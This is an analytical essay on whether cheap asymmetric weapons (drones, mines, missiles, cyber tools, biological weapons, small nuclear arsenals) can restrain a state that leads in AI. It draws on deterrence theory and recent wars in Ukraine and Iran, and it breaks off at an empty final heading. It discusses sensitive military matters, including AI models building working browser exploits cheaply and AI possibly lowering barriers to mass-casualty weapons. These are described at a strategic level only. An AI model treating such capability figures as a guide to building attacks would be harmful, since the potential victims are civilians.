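# Cheap asymmetric weapons as equalizers for states lagging in AI

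## What makes a cheap weapon an equalizer

In military strategy, an equalizer is a capability that lets a weaker state prevent a stronger one from achieving its aims, or make those aims not worth pursuing, without matching its overall power. Small nuclear arsenals are the standard example. More recently, the label has been applied to cheap drones, which Georgetown Security Studies Review's *David vs. Goliath* calls "the great equalizer".

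A few companies in two countries build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. If one state pulls far ahead and uses its lead to improve its weapons, intelligence and planning, most others will be unable to match it. They might still be able to hurt it with drones, mines, missiles, cyber attacks or mass-casualty weapons. Here, "leading state" means the state with the strongest AI and the means to use it, and "lagging state" means any state without frontier AI of its own.

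In military usage, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) summarizes it, an asymmetric strategy avoids an opponent's strength and goes after its weaknesses with different tools. "Asymmetric" therefore describes a method, while "equalizer" describes a result that many asymmetric methods don't achieve.

### Defeating an attack, deterring one, limiting influence

A cheap weapon might defeat an attack already under way, deter a stronger state from attacking, or limit a dominant state's broader influence, including its power to set trade terms, impose sanctions, or decide who governs the weaker state's neighbors. People often conflate these effects when arguing about cheap weapons, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

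Ukraine is mostly evidence about defeating an attack rather than deterring one. Commey cites US Army analysis of how low-cost drones helped Ukraine defend against a larger and better-equipped opponent. But Ukraine built most of its drone fleet after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, so the fleet could not have deterred that invasion. During the Cold War, by contrast, France's forces could not have stopped a Soviet offensive on their own, and its nuclear weapons were meant to deter one by making it not worth starting.

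Neither case shows much about general influence. Even states with nuclear weapons can still be pressured in many ways. Fried notes in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* that conflicts persist below the nuclear threshold, and that adversaries can probe without crossing it. North Korea has nuclear weapons but remains under sanctions. This matters more for AI than for most military technology, because a decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states) need not involve invasion.

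### Denial, punishment and coercion

Denial means deterring or stopping an attack by making it likely to fail. A Ukrainian drone crew practices denial when it destroys tanks before they reach a trench line. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies, describes the power to deny as a way to fend off an attack and also to help prevent one.

Punishment means threatening damage in return, whether or not the attack succeeds. The French force was designed to destroy cities and economic centers, which would not have stopped Soviet divisions from entering France. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao 2019) describes denial as disrupting the aggressor's military forces ("guns"), which improves the odds of countering the aggression. Punishment damages what the aggressor's civilians value ("butter"), which increases what the aggressor loses by attacking.

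Coercion means using threats or limited damage to change another state's decisions. From late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked ships in the Red Sea to put pressure on Israel and its supporters. Georgetown Security Studies Review counts the campaign as a success because it forced container lines to reroute and delayed global trade. Those effects show that the attacks caused damage, but coercion succeeds only if a government changes its policy in response.

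### When a cost becomes unacceptable

No amount of damage is unacceptable in itself. It depends on what the stronger state stands to gain by attacking, or to lose by holding back. A bare-bones version of the calculation looks like this: an attack is worth launching if

p × V > C + q × D

where V is the value of the aim to the stronger state, p the chance of achieving it, C the cost of the fighting, D the damage the weaker state threatens in return, and q the chance that it manages to inflict that damage. Denial lowers p and raises C. Punishment works through q × D.

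Suppose, with made-up numbers, that p is 0.9, C is 5 and q × D is 30. If the aim is worth 20, the attacker expects to gain 18 and lose 35, so it does not attack. If the aim is worth 200, it expects to gain 180 and lose the same 35, so the same arsenal no longer deters it.

French strategists built a nuclear doctrine on what General Pierre Gallois called deterrence of the strong by the weak. Charles de Gaulle said in 1963 that "deterrence is proportional to the stake". France needed only to threaten the Soviet Union with losing more than France was worth, not with annihilation. But Diploweb's *Nuclear deterrence* gives this need for proportion as a reason why nuclear deterrence alone cannot prevent conflict, because a threat to destroy cities is hard to believe when the dispute is over something small.

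Past cases suggest that deterrence depends heavily on how much the aggressor has at stake. In *What Deters and Why*, a RAND study for the US Army, Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018) examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter attacks on other countries, four of them in depth or in related case studies. They concluded that weakly motivated aggressors are easy to deter, while intensely motivated ones can be impossible to deter. They also found that desperation over real or perceived threats drives aggression more often than opportunism does. These findings apply only loosely to a weak state protecting itself, because the cases involve a superpower protecting its partners. Still, they suggest a risk for the weaker side, since weapons that frighten a leading state make attacking their owner more dangerous but can also give the leading state more reason to eliminate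 them.

### What "cheap" means for each weapon

Drones come closest to being cheap in every sense. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, a first-person-view drone, a small racing drone that carries explosives and is steered by a pilot through its camera, costs $400 to $1,000. It puts the Shahed-136, an Iranian long-range drone that flies into its target, at $20,000 to $50,000, and the Patriot interceptor that may have to shoot it down at $4 million. The interceptor therefore costs 80 to 200 times as much as the Shahed, a gap that analysts call the cost-exchange ratio.

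These comparisons slightly overstate the attacker's advantage. The same article describes a $400 drone destroying a $4 million tank, but leaves out the cost of the drones that missed or were jammed. As Commey points out, drones also need production lines, logistics, operators and maintenance, and Ukraine's initial advantage eroded once both sides had drones. The leading state can buy them too. The United States has fired its own cheap one-way drones, called LUCAS, at Iranian targets.

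Mines are cheap to build and lay, and the expense falls on whoever has to find them. Missiles vary more in cost. A simple rocket costs little, but a ballistic missile that can hit a particular building hundreds of kilometers away takes an industry to make. Such a missile is cheap mainly compared with an air force, or with the port or refinery it hits.

Cyber tools are now very cheap to use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI in which an AI model called GLM 5.3 studied security patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so its parameters are public and anyone with the hardware can run it. Commey reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for a long attempt on a simulated network, which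 cost roughly $85 with an Anthropic model and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Those figures cover the cost of running the model at advertised prices. They exclude staff, hardware, and the work of getting into a particular target, which is different for a power grid than for a browser. Building such a model from scratch is expensive, but an attacker can use one that someone else paid to build.

Biological and chemical weapons are cheap mainly relative to the number of people they could kill. Building a working weapon still requires trained people, facilities and testing. Treaties ban both kinds, so a state has to hide its program, which adds expense and makes the weapon harder to use as a threat. Using it could also provoke retaliation far out of proportion to its price. AI might lower the technical costs. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly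 on interviews with national security leaders, lists the size of that reduction among the main open uncertainties.

A small nuclear arsenal is expensive to build and maintain, but it costs less than matching a superpower's whole military. France has its own warheads, missiles, aircraft and submarines, and keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times so that it could retaliate after a surprise attack (a second-strike capability). French doctrine called for "strict sufficiency", meaning an arsenal just large enough to inflict damage that any aggressor would find unacceptable. How large that is depends on the opponent's defenses. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in the French stockpile since 1992, which Fried reads as a possible erosion of strict sufficiency. The arsenal is still a useful benchmark for cheaper weapons because the damage it threatens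 is so hard to ignore. A drone fleet that can burn refineries has to persuade a leading state by threatening far less damage.

### The AI gap in December 2026

American companies have the strongest public models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on a common index as of December 3. Fable 5.2 also set a record on Epoch AI's separate index in November. A few weeks earlier, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as tied for first on Epoch's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

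The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka measures both lags against public models, so the true lags could be longer if labs reached the same scores earlier in private.

The gap is longer in cyber, the ability most directly usable as a weapon. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The UK institute's estimate in July 2026 was four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. A gap of months can still mean a large difference in ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American government test of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. The model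 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap also may not keep closing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls and other pressures could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

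Computing power is distributed much more unevenly than model quality. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. China is therefore hard to classify as either leading or lagging, because it is months behind in models but has roughly a seventh of the American computing power.

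Everyone else shares the remaining 18% or so. Russia, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine have no frontier model or leading open-weight model of their own, but they can download a Chinese open-weight model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, and Commey concludes that a "downloadable" model is far from "usable" for anyone without such equipment. The chip requirement is a real obstacle for a militia, but even a government under sanctions can probably get 64. It would have a harder time getting enough to run thousands of copies at once.

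### A lag of months, or a lead that changes what a state can build

A three-month lag in AI may be a nuisance or a catastrophe, depending on how AI turns into military power. Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases. If abilities improve gradually as resources grow, a lagging state works with slightly older tools. If they improve in abrupt jumps, the first state to cross a threshold may be able to build things the others cannot counter. Between these cases they place "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas, such as cyber.

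Their example of a jump concerns nuclear arsenals. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, and missile submarines might no longer be able to hide. France's deterrent depends on their ability to do so. In this hypothetical scenario, a lead in AI could undo the strongest equalizer there is without the leading state building a better bomb.

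At the same tenfold pace, a present lag of three months would equal two and a half years of ordinary research, and a lag of seven months would equal nearly six years. Many major weapons take longer than that to get from design to service. So the months alone may matter less than whether a lagging state can run enough copies of a model and has the laboratories and factories to use the results. Lagging states seem to be at a greater disadvantage in chips than in models. If AI that speeds up science needs far more computing than anyone has yet bought, Pruet and colleagues think only the United States and perhaps China could develop it, and that other nations would risk "military irrelevancy".

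A state that leads in AI models still has to turn them into better weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, has said that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. A leading state with a slow procurement system could waste much of its head start.

Whether cheap weapons can hold such a state back comes down to four questions:

- **Can defense become as cheap as attack?** A drone that costs a hundredth of its interceptor is a problem for the defender only as long as the interceptor stays that expensive.
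- **Can the leading state destroy the weapons first?** Better sensing and planning might let it find launchers, workshops and even submarines before their owner can use them.
- **Does the damage change policy?** A leading state that believes its survival or permanent supremacy is at stake may put up with losses that would have ended a smaller war.
- **Can a lagging state get the AI it needs?** Open-weight models a few months old may be enough to guide a drone and still fall well short of what it takes to break into a well-defended network.

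## The view that cheap weapons will keep a leading state in check

People who expect cheap weapons to restrain a leading state usually argue in four steps. Precise weapons have become cheap, weak states can build them in large numbers, and strong states have more expensive things to lose. A weak state can therefore make the losses from attacking or dominating it outweigh the benefits. There is now a lot of evidence for the first three steps, which are about weapons and battles. The last step is about politics and is much harder to show.

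The first two steps draw most on the work of Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He calls the combination "precise mass," meaning large numbers of low-cost weapons that are also accurate.

### Precision became cheap

In World War II, fewer than 20% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets, according to *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024). By the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft were using laser-guided bombs very effectively, and for roughly two decades afterwards the United States had a near-monopoly on long-range precision strike. Horowitz and Schwartz give three reasons for this. A state needed sensors to find the target, aircraft or submarines to carry the weapon, and guided munitions, all at once. Most of that equipment was very expensive. Using it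 together also required trained people and a doctrine.

A statistical analysis suggests that the American lead discouraged some countries from competing on the same terms. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who commanded Iran's Revolutionary Guard from 2007 to 2019, said openly that Iran had chosen asymmetric warfare because its enemy had better technology.

The barriers have since fallen. Horowitz and Schwartz point to better manufacturing, commercial satellites, and the spread of knowledge about guidance. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College's press, attributes cheap precision to computers becoming much cheaper and lighter. The usual example is Iran's Shahed-136. In *Iran's Drone Advantage* (2026), Horowitz and Kahn put its range at 940 to 1,240 miles and its cost at around $35,000. The American Switchblade 600, which the Pentagon rushed to Ukraine in 2022,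 flies less than 60 miles and can cost $120,000.

Defenders shoot down most Shaheds, but Horowitz and Schwartz argue that the attacker can accept a success rate of only 10 or 20%. At $35,000 per drone, each hit would then cost $175,000 to $350,000. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, estimates that a basic Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $1.4 million. This comparison overstates the drone's advantage because a Tomahawk carries a much larger warhead, though the drone's smaller one is often enough for a fuel tank or a parked aircraft.

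### Weak states can build in numbers

Ukraine, whose economy ranks 57th in the world, could already make four million drones a year by late 2024. Russia is aiming for up to 1,000 of its Shahed copies a day in 2026. Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, contrast this with the supply of Patriot interceptors. Lockheed Martin made about 600 in 2025 and hopes to reach 2,000 by 2027.

The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. By March 2 the United Arab Emirates had reported 174 ballistic missiles, 8 cruise missiles and 689 drones aimed at its territory. After eight days the count was 246 missiles and 1,422 drones, according to Zakaria in *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*. Defenders normally fire two interceptors at each incoming threat, as Feldstein (2026) notes in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War*. If the UAE had relied only on Patriot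 interceptors, it would have needed 348 for the first 174 ballistic missiles alone, more than half of the Patriot interceptors Lockheed produced in 2025.

The second step therefore looks sound for recent wars but shakier for weak states in general. Millions of cheap drones still cost billions of dollars. Stratfor reports that Ukraine set aside over $2.6 billion to buy 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, or nearly $600 each. Ukraine also relies on foreign suppliers for critical electronics and specialized explosives, which it can bring in through friendly neighbors. Georgetown Security Studies Review stresses how easily anyone can buy motors, flight controllers and video transmitters on the world market, where the Chinese firm DJI has dominated. That helps a state resisting Russia or the United States, but if China were the leading state, its opponents would be buying drone parts from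 the country they hoped to restrain.

A weak state also has to protect its arms factories. *The Arsenal as the Battlefield*, from the Washington defense think tank CSBA, suggests that the destruction of Iran's arms industry may be a more important sign of what is to come than the drones.

### The strong have more to lose

According to Feldstein, Iranian strikes damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at military sites across the Middle East. These included a $540 million E-3 radar plane parked at a Saudi air base and the $300 million radar of a missile defense battery in Jordan. Iran could have bought about 15,000 Shahed drones for the price of the plane.

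But the dollar cost of a state's losses is a poor guide to how much they hurt it. Feldstein puts the damage to Iran's economy at $270 billion, or 57% of its GDP, on top of at least 1,700 deaths and the loss of most of its senior leaders. American costs exceeded $25 billion, which is less than 0.1% of American GDP. A state that leads in AI, and grows richer because of it, could afford such costs even more easily.

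Iran partly got around this by striking other countries' energy facilities. It hit over eighty in the region and severely damaged a third of them. The Gulf states bore these losses first, and the United States was affected only to the extent that it cared about its partners or the price of oil. Whether a weak state can restrain a leading state this way depends on how much the leading state still needs the countries within the weak state's range.

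### From raising costs to changing minds

Advocates of cheap weapons differ considerably on how much the weapons can help weaker states. Horowitz's claim is modest, and he does not promise that a weak state will get its way. He and Kahn write that precise mass gives weaker states "new and expanding options", and he and Schwartz expect it to complement submarines and stealth aircraft, which can survive because they are hard to find.

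Stratfor's report of November 2025 goes further. It says the war in Ukraine suggests that cheap technology can change a larger power's decisions about using force, or at least let a small power hold out longer. But Stratfor says this depended on Ukraine having money, flexible institutions, a population willing to bear losses, and targets within reach, such as the Black Sea Fleet. It also warns that the narrowing of the gap may be temporary, since larger powers can copy the weapons and develop countermeasures. For measurable results, Stratfor cites the extra resources Russia had to spend on air defense, electronic warfare and procurement. This spending shows that Russia's aims became more expensive to pursue, not that Russia gave them up.

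The Georgetown essay makes the boldest case, arguing that cheap drones let smaller powers "effectively defeat their adversaries" without sophisticated conventional forces and that the age of multi-million-dollar weapons is ending. Valeriy Borovyk, the founder of a Ukrainian drone company, made a similar claim to The New Yorker, quoted in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*: "Any country can do what we are doing to a bigger country." The Georgetown essay relies heavily on the destruction of expensive equipment and says little about why losing it should make a government stop.

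In a 2026 essay for Asia Times, the foreign policy commentator Leon Hadar concedes that drones can't hold territory or install governments, but argues that they can exhaust a superpower until it "simply stops showing up". Hadar thinks the evidence that drones can alter a superpower's political calculations is "rather unambiguous", and cites Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine used smuggled drones to attack five Russian air bases in June 2025. The raid was highly successful, but Russia was still fighting nine months later.

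Exhaustion also works best against a state that can lose without endangering itself, as the stronger side could in each of Hadar's precedents (Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan). The political scientists Andrew Mack and Ivan Arreguín-Toft have studied why weak states sometimes win such wars, and they emphasize motivation and strategy more than the price of weapons. Supporting the fourth step would require cases in which a strong state gave up an aim it cared about because of cheap weapons rather than domestic politics, allies or a nuclear threat.

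### The strong can buy cheap weapons too

The United States can easily afford any weapon that Iran can afford. The American LUCAS drone, a copy of the Shahed, went from concept to readiness in about 18 months, compared with an average of six years for American weapons programs. Horowitz and Kahn calculate that the $800 million the Pentagon had reportedly spent on Tomahawks in the war would have bought 23,000 LUCAS drones. Horowitz has spent much of the past two years urging Washington to buy such weapons, most recently in a May 2026 article on the US Navy. China has a program to field a million tactical drones in 2026, according to Hadar, while the United States bought 50,000 in 2025.

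Cheap weapons have looked like equalizers partly because the United States has been slow to field them. It puts less than 0.5% of its defense budget into this, a choice that a leading state could reverse.

If the leading state also had cheap weapons, that would not entirely cancel the weaker side's advantage. A stockpile of LUCAS drones does nothing to protect a radar in Jordan. Both sides would be able to hurt each other cheaply, and the richer one would still have more exposed to attack. But it could also replace its losses faster, and hit the weaker state's workshops without using up its best missiles. Since both sides can own cheap weapons, the case for them as equalizers has to rest on what each side has exposed and how much each cares about the outcome.

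### Why AI might favor the weaker side

AI could strengthen the argument at several points. Horowitz already counts AI and autonomy as ingredients of precise mass (Council on Foreign Relations, *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*). Felix Choussat, who researches the geopolitics of AI at the Center for AI Safety, takes the idea much further in a series of essays on the forum LessWrong. His *AI and Cheap Weapons* starts from two trends: AI will help people design cheap, very lethal weapons, and the price of AI that can do this will keep falling.

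Choussat separates weapons that are scarce because of materials from weapons that are scarce because of knowledge. Nuclear weapons require enrichment and heavy industry, which advice cannot replace, while cyber weapons require almost nothing except skill. Choussat places biological weapons much closer to cyber weapons, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money but failed in its attempts at biological weapons because it understood them poorly. On this view, a capable AI model could have supplied the knowledge the cult lacked.

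That example applies more to cults than to states. A government can hire biologists, train them for years and give them laboratories, so a lack of expertise holds it back less. AI of this kind might therefore help terrorist groups more than it helps the lagging states that want an equalizer.

A stronger point in the weaker side's favor is that AI models can be copied. Anyone who steals, buys or downloads a frontier model also gets its offensive capabilities. Kembery (2024) argues in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that current controls assume powerful AI will always need enormous computing facilities. If smaller, open models become good enough, governments will find it harder to detect who is training or modifying them. For now, though, lagging states are short of chips.

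Pilots and radio signals are the scarce resources in drone warfare. Human pilots still steer most small attack drones, by radio or through a long fiber-optic cable. Choussat (2026), in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, puts the share of drones that never reach their targets at 75%. Jamming, which drowns out the pilot's signal or feeds the drone a false position, is an important reason. A drone that makes all its decisions on board doesn't need a trained pilot or a pilot's signal. According to Ukraine's security service, AI took over during Spiderweb when drones lost contact with their pilots. Cheap guidance modules now do something similar for the last stretch of ordinary attacks.

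Full autonomy is harder, because a battlefield drone has to tell a camouflaged enemy from a friend, see through decoys and find the weak point of an armored vehicle. Choussat thinks these tasks still need humans, and warns that attacking civilians requires much less capability from a drone. If so, autonomy may help weak states with punishment before it helps them with denial. Choussat expects the United States and China to get fully autonomous drones first but to gain little from them, while "rogue states" gain a new way to threaten cities. To make that threat, a weak state would have to get its drones within reach of a distant leading state and convince that state that it would accept the retaliation.

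Replacing experts with software does not always favor the side with fewer experts. The best-documented example so far comes from the United States. Feldstein reports that the Pentagon needed 2,000 people for targeting in the 2003 Iraq war, and that by 2020, 20 soldiers could handle the same volume with Maven, its AI targeting system. The United States had plenty of bombs but too few analysts, so software that did the analysts' work let it use far more of its bombs. A state with good software but few missiles would gain much less.

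### If attack stays easier than defense

The effects described so far could be temporary, because defenders adapt. A more radical argument is that defenders never fully catch up. A technology is "offense-dominant" when attacking something costs far less than protecting it. Suppose that at every level of technology there is at least one offense-dominant weapon that a weak state can afford. Then even if a hegemon had a thousand times its rivals' wealth and much better AI, they could still destroy its cities, and it would have to bargain with governments it could otherwise ignore.

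The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the underlying worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that progress might, for example, make it easy for anybody with basic training in biology to kill millions. Choussat adds that a government that couldn't get nuclear weapons might build such a weapon as a "fail-deadly" deterrent, which would cause a catastrophe if an enemy destroyed its owner. The weapon could be so destructive that deterrence would be its only use.

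The argument's main strength is that the leading state has to close off every route to catastrophe, while the weak state needs only one. Their bargaining might resemble bargaining between nuclear powers. Researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, observe that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Yet on issues Russia cares about enough, it can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war, and that limits what Washington can demand. This is good evidence that a much poorer state can limit what a richer one can demand if it has a weapon of that kind. It is no evidence that cheap drones, or anything else a poor state could build today without a nuclear program, would have the same effect.

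"Offense-dominant" can also mean either that anyone can wreck a city or that a strong army can easily overrun its neighbors. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, points out that some theorists expect the number of states to fall in offense-dominant periods, because strong states conquer weak ones. A weapon protects weak states only if it is good at destroying things and bad at disarming an opponent. If AI made every kind of attack easier, including strikes on hidden arsenals, the leading state would have a strong reason to strike first.

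If one poor government can afford a weapon, so can many others, along with some groups that no threat of retaliation would deter. A hegemon could not strike a reliable bargain with all of them, which would give it another reason to try to stop them from getting the weapon at all. In a later post, Choussat sees "global preventative policing", such as restrictions on the spread of AI, as the way to deal with cheap ultra-destructive technology. A commenter on *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, another essay in the series, adds that a state with very advanced AI could use it to improve its own security and sabotage other countries' AI projects.

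A lagging state would have to finish its weapon before any of that began, and Choussat doubts that even a finished weapon would protect it for long. In *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, Choussat concludes that nuclear arsenals mainly give a state time to build up its own AI and find better ways to retaliate. A nuclear state that can't develop or deploy AI can't make good use of that time, and Choussat expects it to lose eventually.

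## The view that the stronger state will cancel them

Many military analysts expect cheap weapons to lose most of their advantage as stronger states learn to counter them. Two different arguments lead to this conclusion, and people often confuse them. The adaptation argument is that a new weapon works well until opponents adjust to it, after which the better-trained and better-organized force gets the most out of it. This requires no lead in AI. The decisive-lead argument is that a state far enough ahead in AI could make every equalizer obsolete at about the same time. A century of wars supports the adaptation argument but doesn't show that cheap weapons stop working. They would stop working if the assumptions of the decisive-lead argument held, but nobody has been able to test those assumptions.

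### Hiders and finders

The most careful version of the adaptation argument comes from Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, who published *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* in *International Security* in 2022. They argue that sensors and missiles have improved so much since the 1960s that either side in an air war can usually destroy whatever it can see, so air war has become a contest to find the enemy while staying hidden.

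Hiding is hard for both sides. A radar has to send out signals to search the sky, and those signals give away its position. An aircraft has nothing to take cover behind and stands out against an empty background. To do well, a force needs jammers, decoys, a network linking several types of sensor and missile, and crews who know when to switch a radar off and move it. In this theory, drones have to hide like any other aircraft. The theory builds on the work of Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, who argues that armies have survived modern firepower since World War I by spreading out, using cover and concealment, and combining different kinds of forces.

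Calcara and colleagues then worked out what each view predicted. If drones were revolutionary, they would evade or destroy air defenses. Weaker sides would rely on them most, especially when close to defeat, and close combat would become unnecessary. If the hider-finder theory was right, drone losses would depend on both sides' skill and equipment, the stronger side would use drones more, and infantry would still have to take ground. They tested these predictions against three wars that enthusiasts often cite as proof of a drone revolution.

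In Libya, Turkey gave the UN-recognized government in Tripoli twelve Bayraktar TB2 drones between May and July 2019. The rival army of Khalifa Haftar, which had Russian-made air defenses from the United Arab Emirates, destroyed nearly all the drones within a few months. By mid-2020 Tripoli had lost 22 of its 24 drones. The balance shifted when Turkey sent two surface-to-air missile batteries and an electronic warfare system that jammed Haftar's radars, which let Tripoli's drones get through. In May 2020 Haftar's crews switched off their radars, aimed with optical sensors instead, and started shooting down drones again, but it was too late to change the outcome.

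In early 2020, Turkish forces attacking around Idlib, Syria, located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed Syrian radars, and struck the soldiers with drones and artillery. Turkey abruptly lost its advantage when Syrian units switched from phones to paper messages.

In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan turned old An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted decoys. Armenian crews switched on their radars to track them, which revealed the radars' positions. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed around sixty air defense systems in the opening phase, most of them designed in the 1960s and 1970s. Fog grounded the drones during the most important battle, for the city of Shusha, where about 400 special forces troops fought street by street after a five-day march.

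Calcara and colleagues found that drones helped the stronger side more in all three wars. Azerbaijan spent over three times as much on defense as Armenia in 2020. In desperation, the losing sides turned to weapons other than drones. Armenia fired ballistic missiles, and the Syrian government dropped barrel bombs.

The evidence on drone losses is convincing, but the evidence that drones favor the strong is less clear, because much of each side's strength in Libya consisted of equipment from foreign patrons. Foreigners also made, supplied and operated all the drones there, so the case is weak evidence about a state that builds its own by the thousand. Libya does show that a capable patron may need to send very little to reverse the course of a drone war.

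### Adaptation in Ukraine

Biddle applied similar reasoning to Ukraine in a Military Times article, *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). Germany lost 113% of its starting tank force in 1943 and 122% in 1944, and few people concluded then that the tank was finished. Many people drew that conclusion after Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half.

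Biddle also estimated that Ukrainian artillery, with drones spotting its targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in World War II and two in World War I. Biddle calls this a steady continuation of a long trend, which seems to understate the change somewhat, since eight is nearly three times the World War II figure. The estimate also depends on Ukraine's own count of Russian casualties.

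His explanation is that both sides adapted. Russia learned to jam the GPS signals that guide US-supplied HIMARS rockets, and both armies learned to disperse and hide. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion about the war up to August 2023. Russia kept copying Ukraine's inventions. Ukraine pioneered the use of racing drones as flying bombs, and by the summer of 2023 Russia was using them against Ukraine's counteroffensive. Because the parts were commercial, neither side could keep an invention to itself for long.

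### Small drones by the million

The main objection to this argument is that its evidence predates the small drones now used in large numbers at the front in Ukraine. Calcara and colleagues studied only drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms at takeoff. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, a companion article by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), explains that small drones were left out because their limited range and payload make their effects tactical at most.

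Recent evidence from Ukraine weakens that reason. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, reports that Ukraine made and used about four million drones in 2025, the vast majority of them small. He writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's personnel and cause over 80% of enemy casualties. For his 2023 calculation, Biddle assumed that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties. Both casualty figures are rough, but if they are close to right, drones replaced artillery as the main cause of Russian casualties in about two years. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, which draws on an October 2025 visit, describes vehicle movement within 15 kilometers of the front as "difficult to impossible".

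High losses also matter less when the drones are cheap. CNAS found that both armies preferred buying more commercial drones to protecting the ones they had from jamming. Tripoli's loss of 22 of its 24 TB2s was a disaster, but losing 22 of 24 racing drones at $500 each would cost $11,000, which is a good trade if the other two disable a howitzer.

Zagorodnyuk adds a more theoretical objection, that Western doctrine treats control of the air as one thing, while in Ukraine it varies by altitude. An army can keep enemy jets away and still face constant attack from drones flying tens or hundreds of meters above the ground. *Drone Hype and Airpower Amnesia*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argues by contrast that small drones are reshaping ground combat rather than air warfare. This preserves the hider-finder theory as an account of air war, but it is a large concession to the case for drones as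 equalizers, because weaker states tend to worry most about a ground invasion.

The companion article's technical points are more convincing. A drone's small size gives it limited protection from radar, because detection range varies with the fourth root of how strongly a target reflects the signal. A drone that reflects one-sixteenth as much is still visible at half the distance. Flying low helps less if the defender puts radars on masts, hills or aircraft. The advances in sensors and machine learning that improve drones also improve air defenses, so the drones of 2035 should be compared with the radars of 2035, not those of today. A leading state would probably gain most from these advances, although it would also have to protect its radars.

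Armies have adapted to small drones, as Biddle would predict, but this has not made attacking easy again. Biddle uses comparisons with the world wars to assess whether drones have transformed warfare, but a weaker state needs to know whether drones can help it avoid defeat. A war like that of 1916 is terrible for everyone in it, but for a country whose neighbor expected to overrun it quickly, it is still much better than losing.

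### Denial without control

According to a 2026 essay from the Hoover Institution, drones are "a tool of denial, not of control". Ukraine can use them to inflict very heavy losses on an assault, but it can't retake lost land with drones alone. Its 2024 incursion into Russia's Kursk region also required troops and armor. Drones can sink ships and close a strait, but they can't make the strait safe to sail through. The essay also credits American airpower, rather than cheap weapons, with seriously degrading Iran's arsenal and its capacity to rebuild it.

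The distinction between denial and control seems right, and it rules out some of the bolder claims about cheap weapons. But it is a problem only for a weaker state that needs to take something. In the Strait of Hormuz, the United States needed control while Iran needed only denial. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reports that the American campaign carried out over 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Even so, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in that time, and it still had a stranglehold on the strait in June.

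The Hoover essay's other main claim is that drone technology changes within weeks or months, so the advantage goes to forces that let front-line units choose and order their own equipment. Its example of doing this well is Ukraine, the smaller country. This counts against the view that the stronger side will adapt best, since a state with the best AI in the world could still take six years to buy a drone.

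AI might change that by speeding up adaptation. If a model could study a captured drone and write new jamming software overnight, the leading state might adapt several times before its opponent adapted once. Some people also expect superpowers to regain the advantage in drones because they have more data to train them on. The adaptation argument holds only if both sides can keep responding to each other, and under the decisive-lead argument the weaker side no longer can.

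### A lead that makes everything obsolete at once

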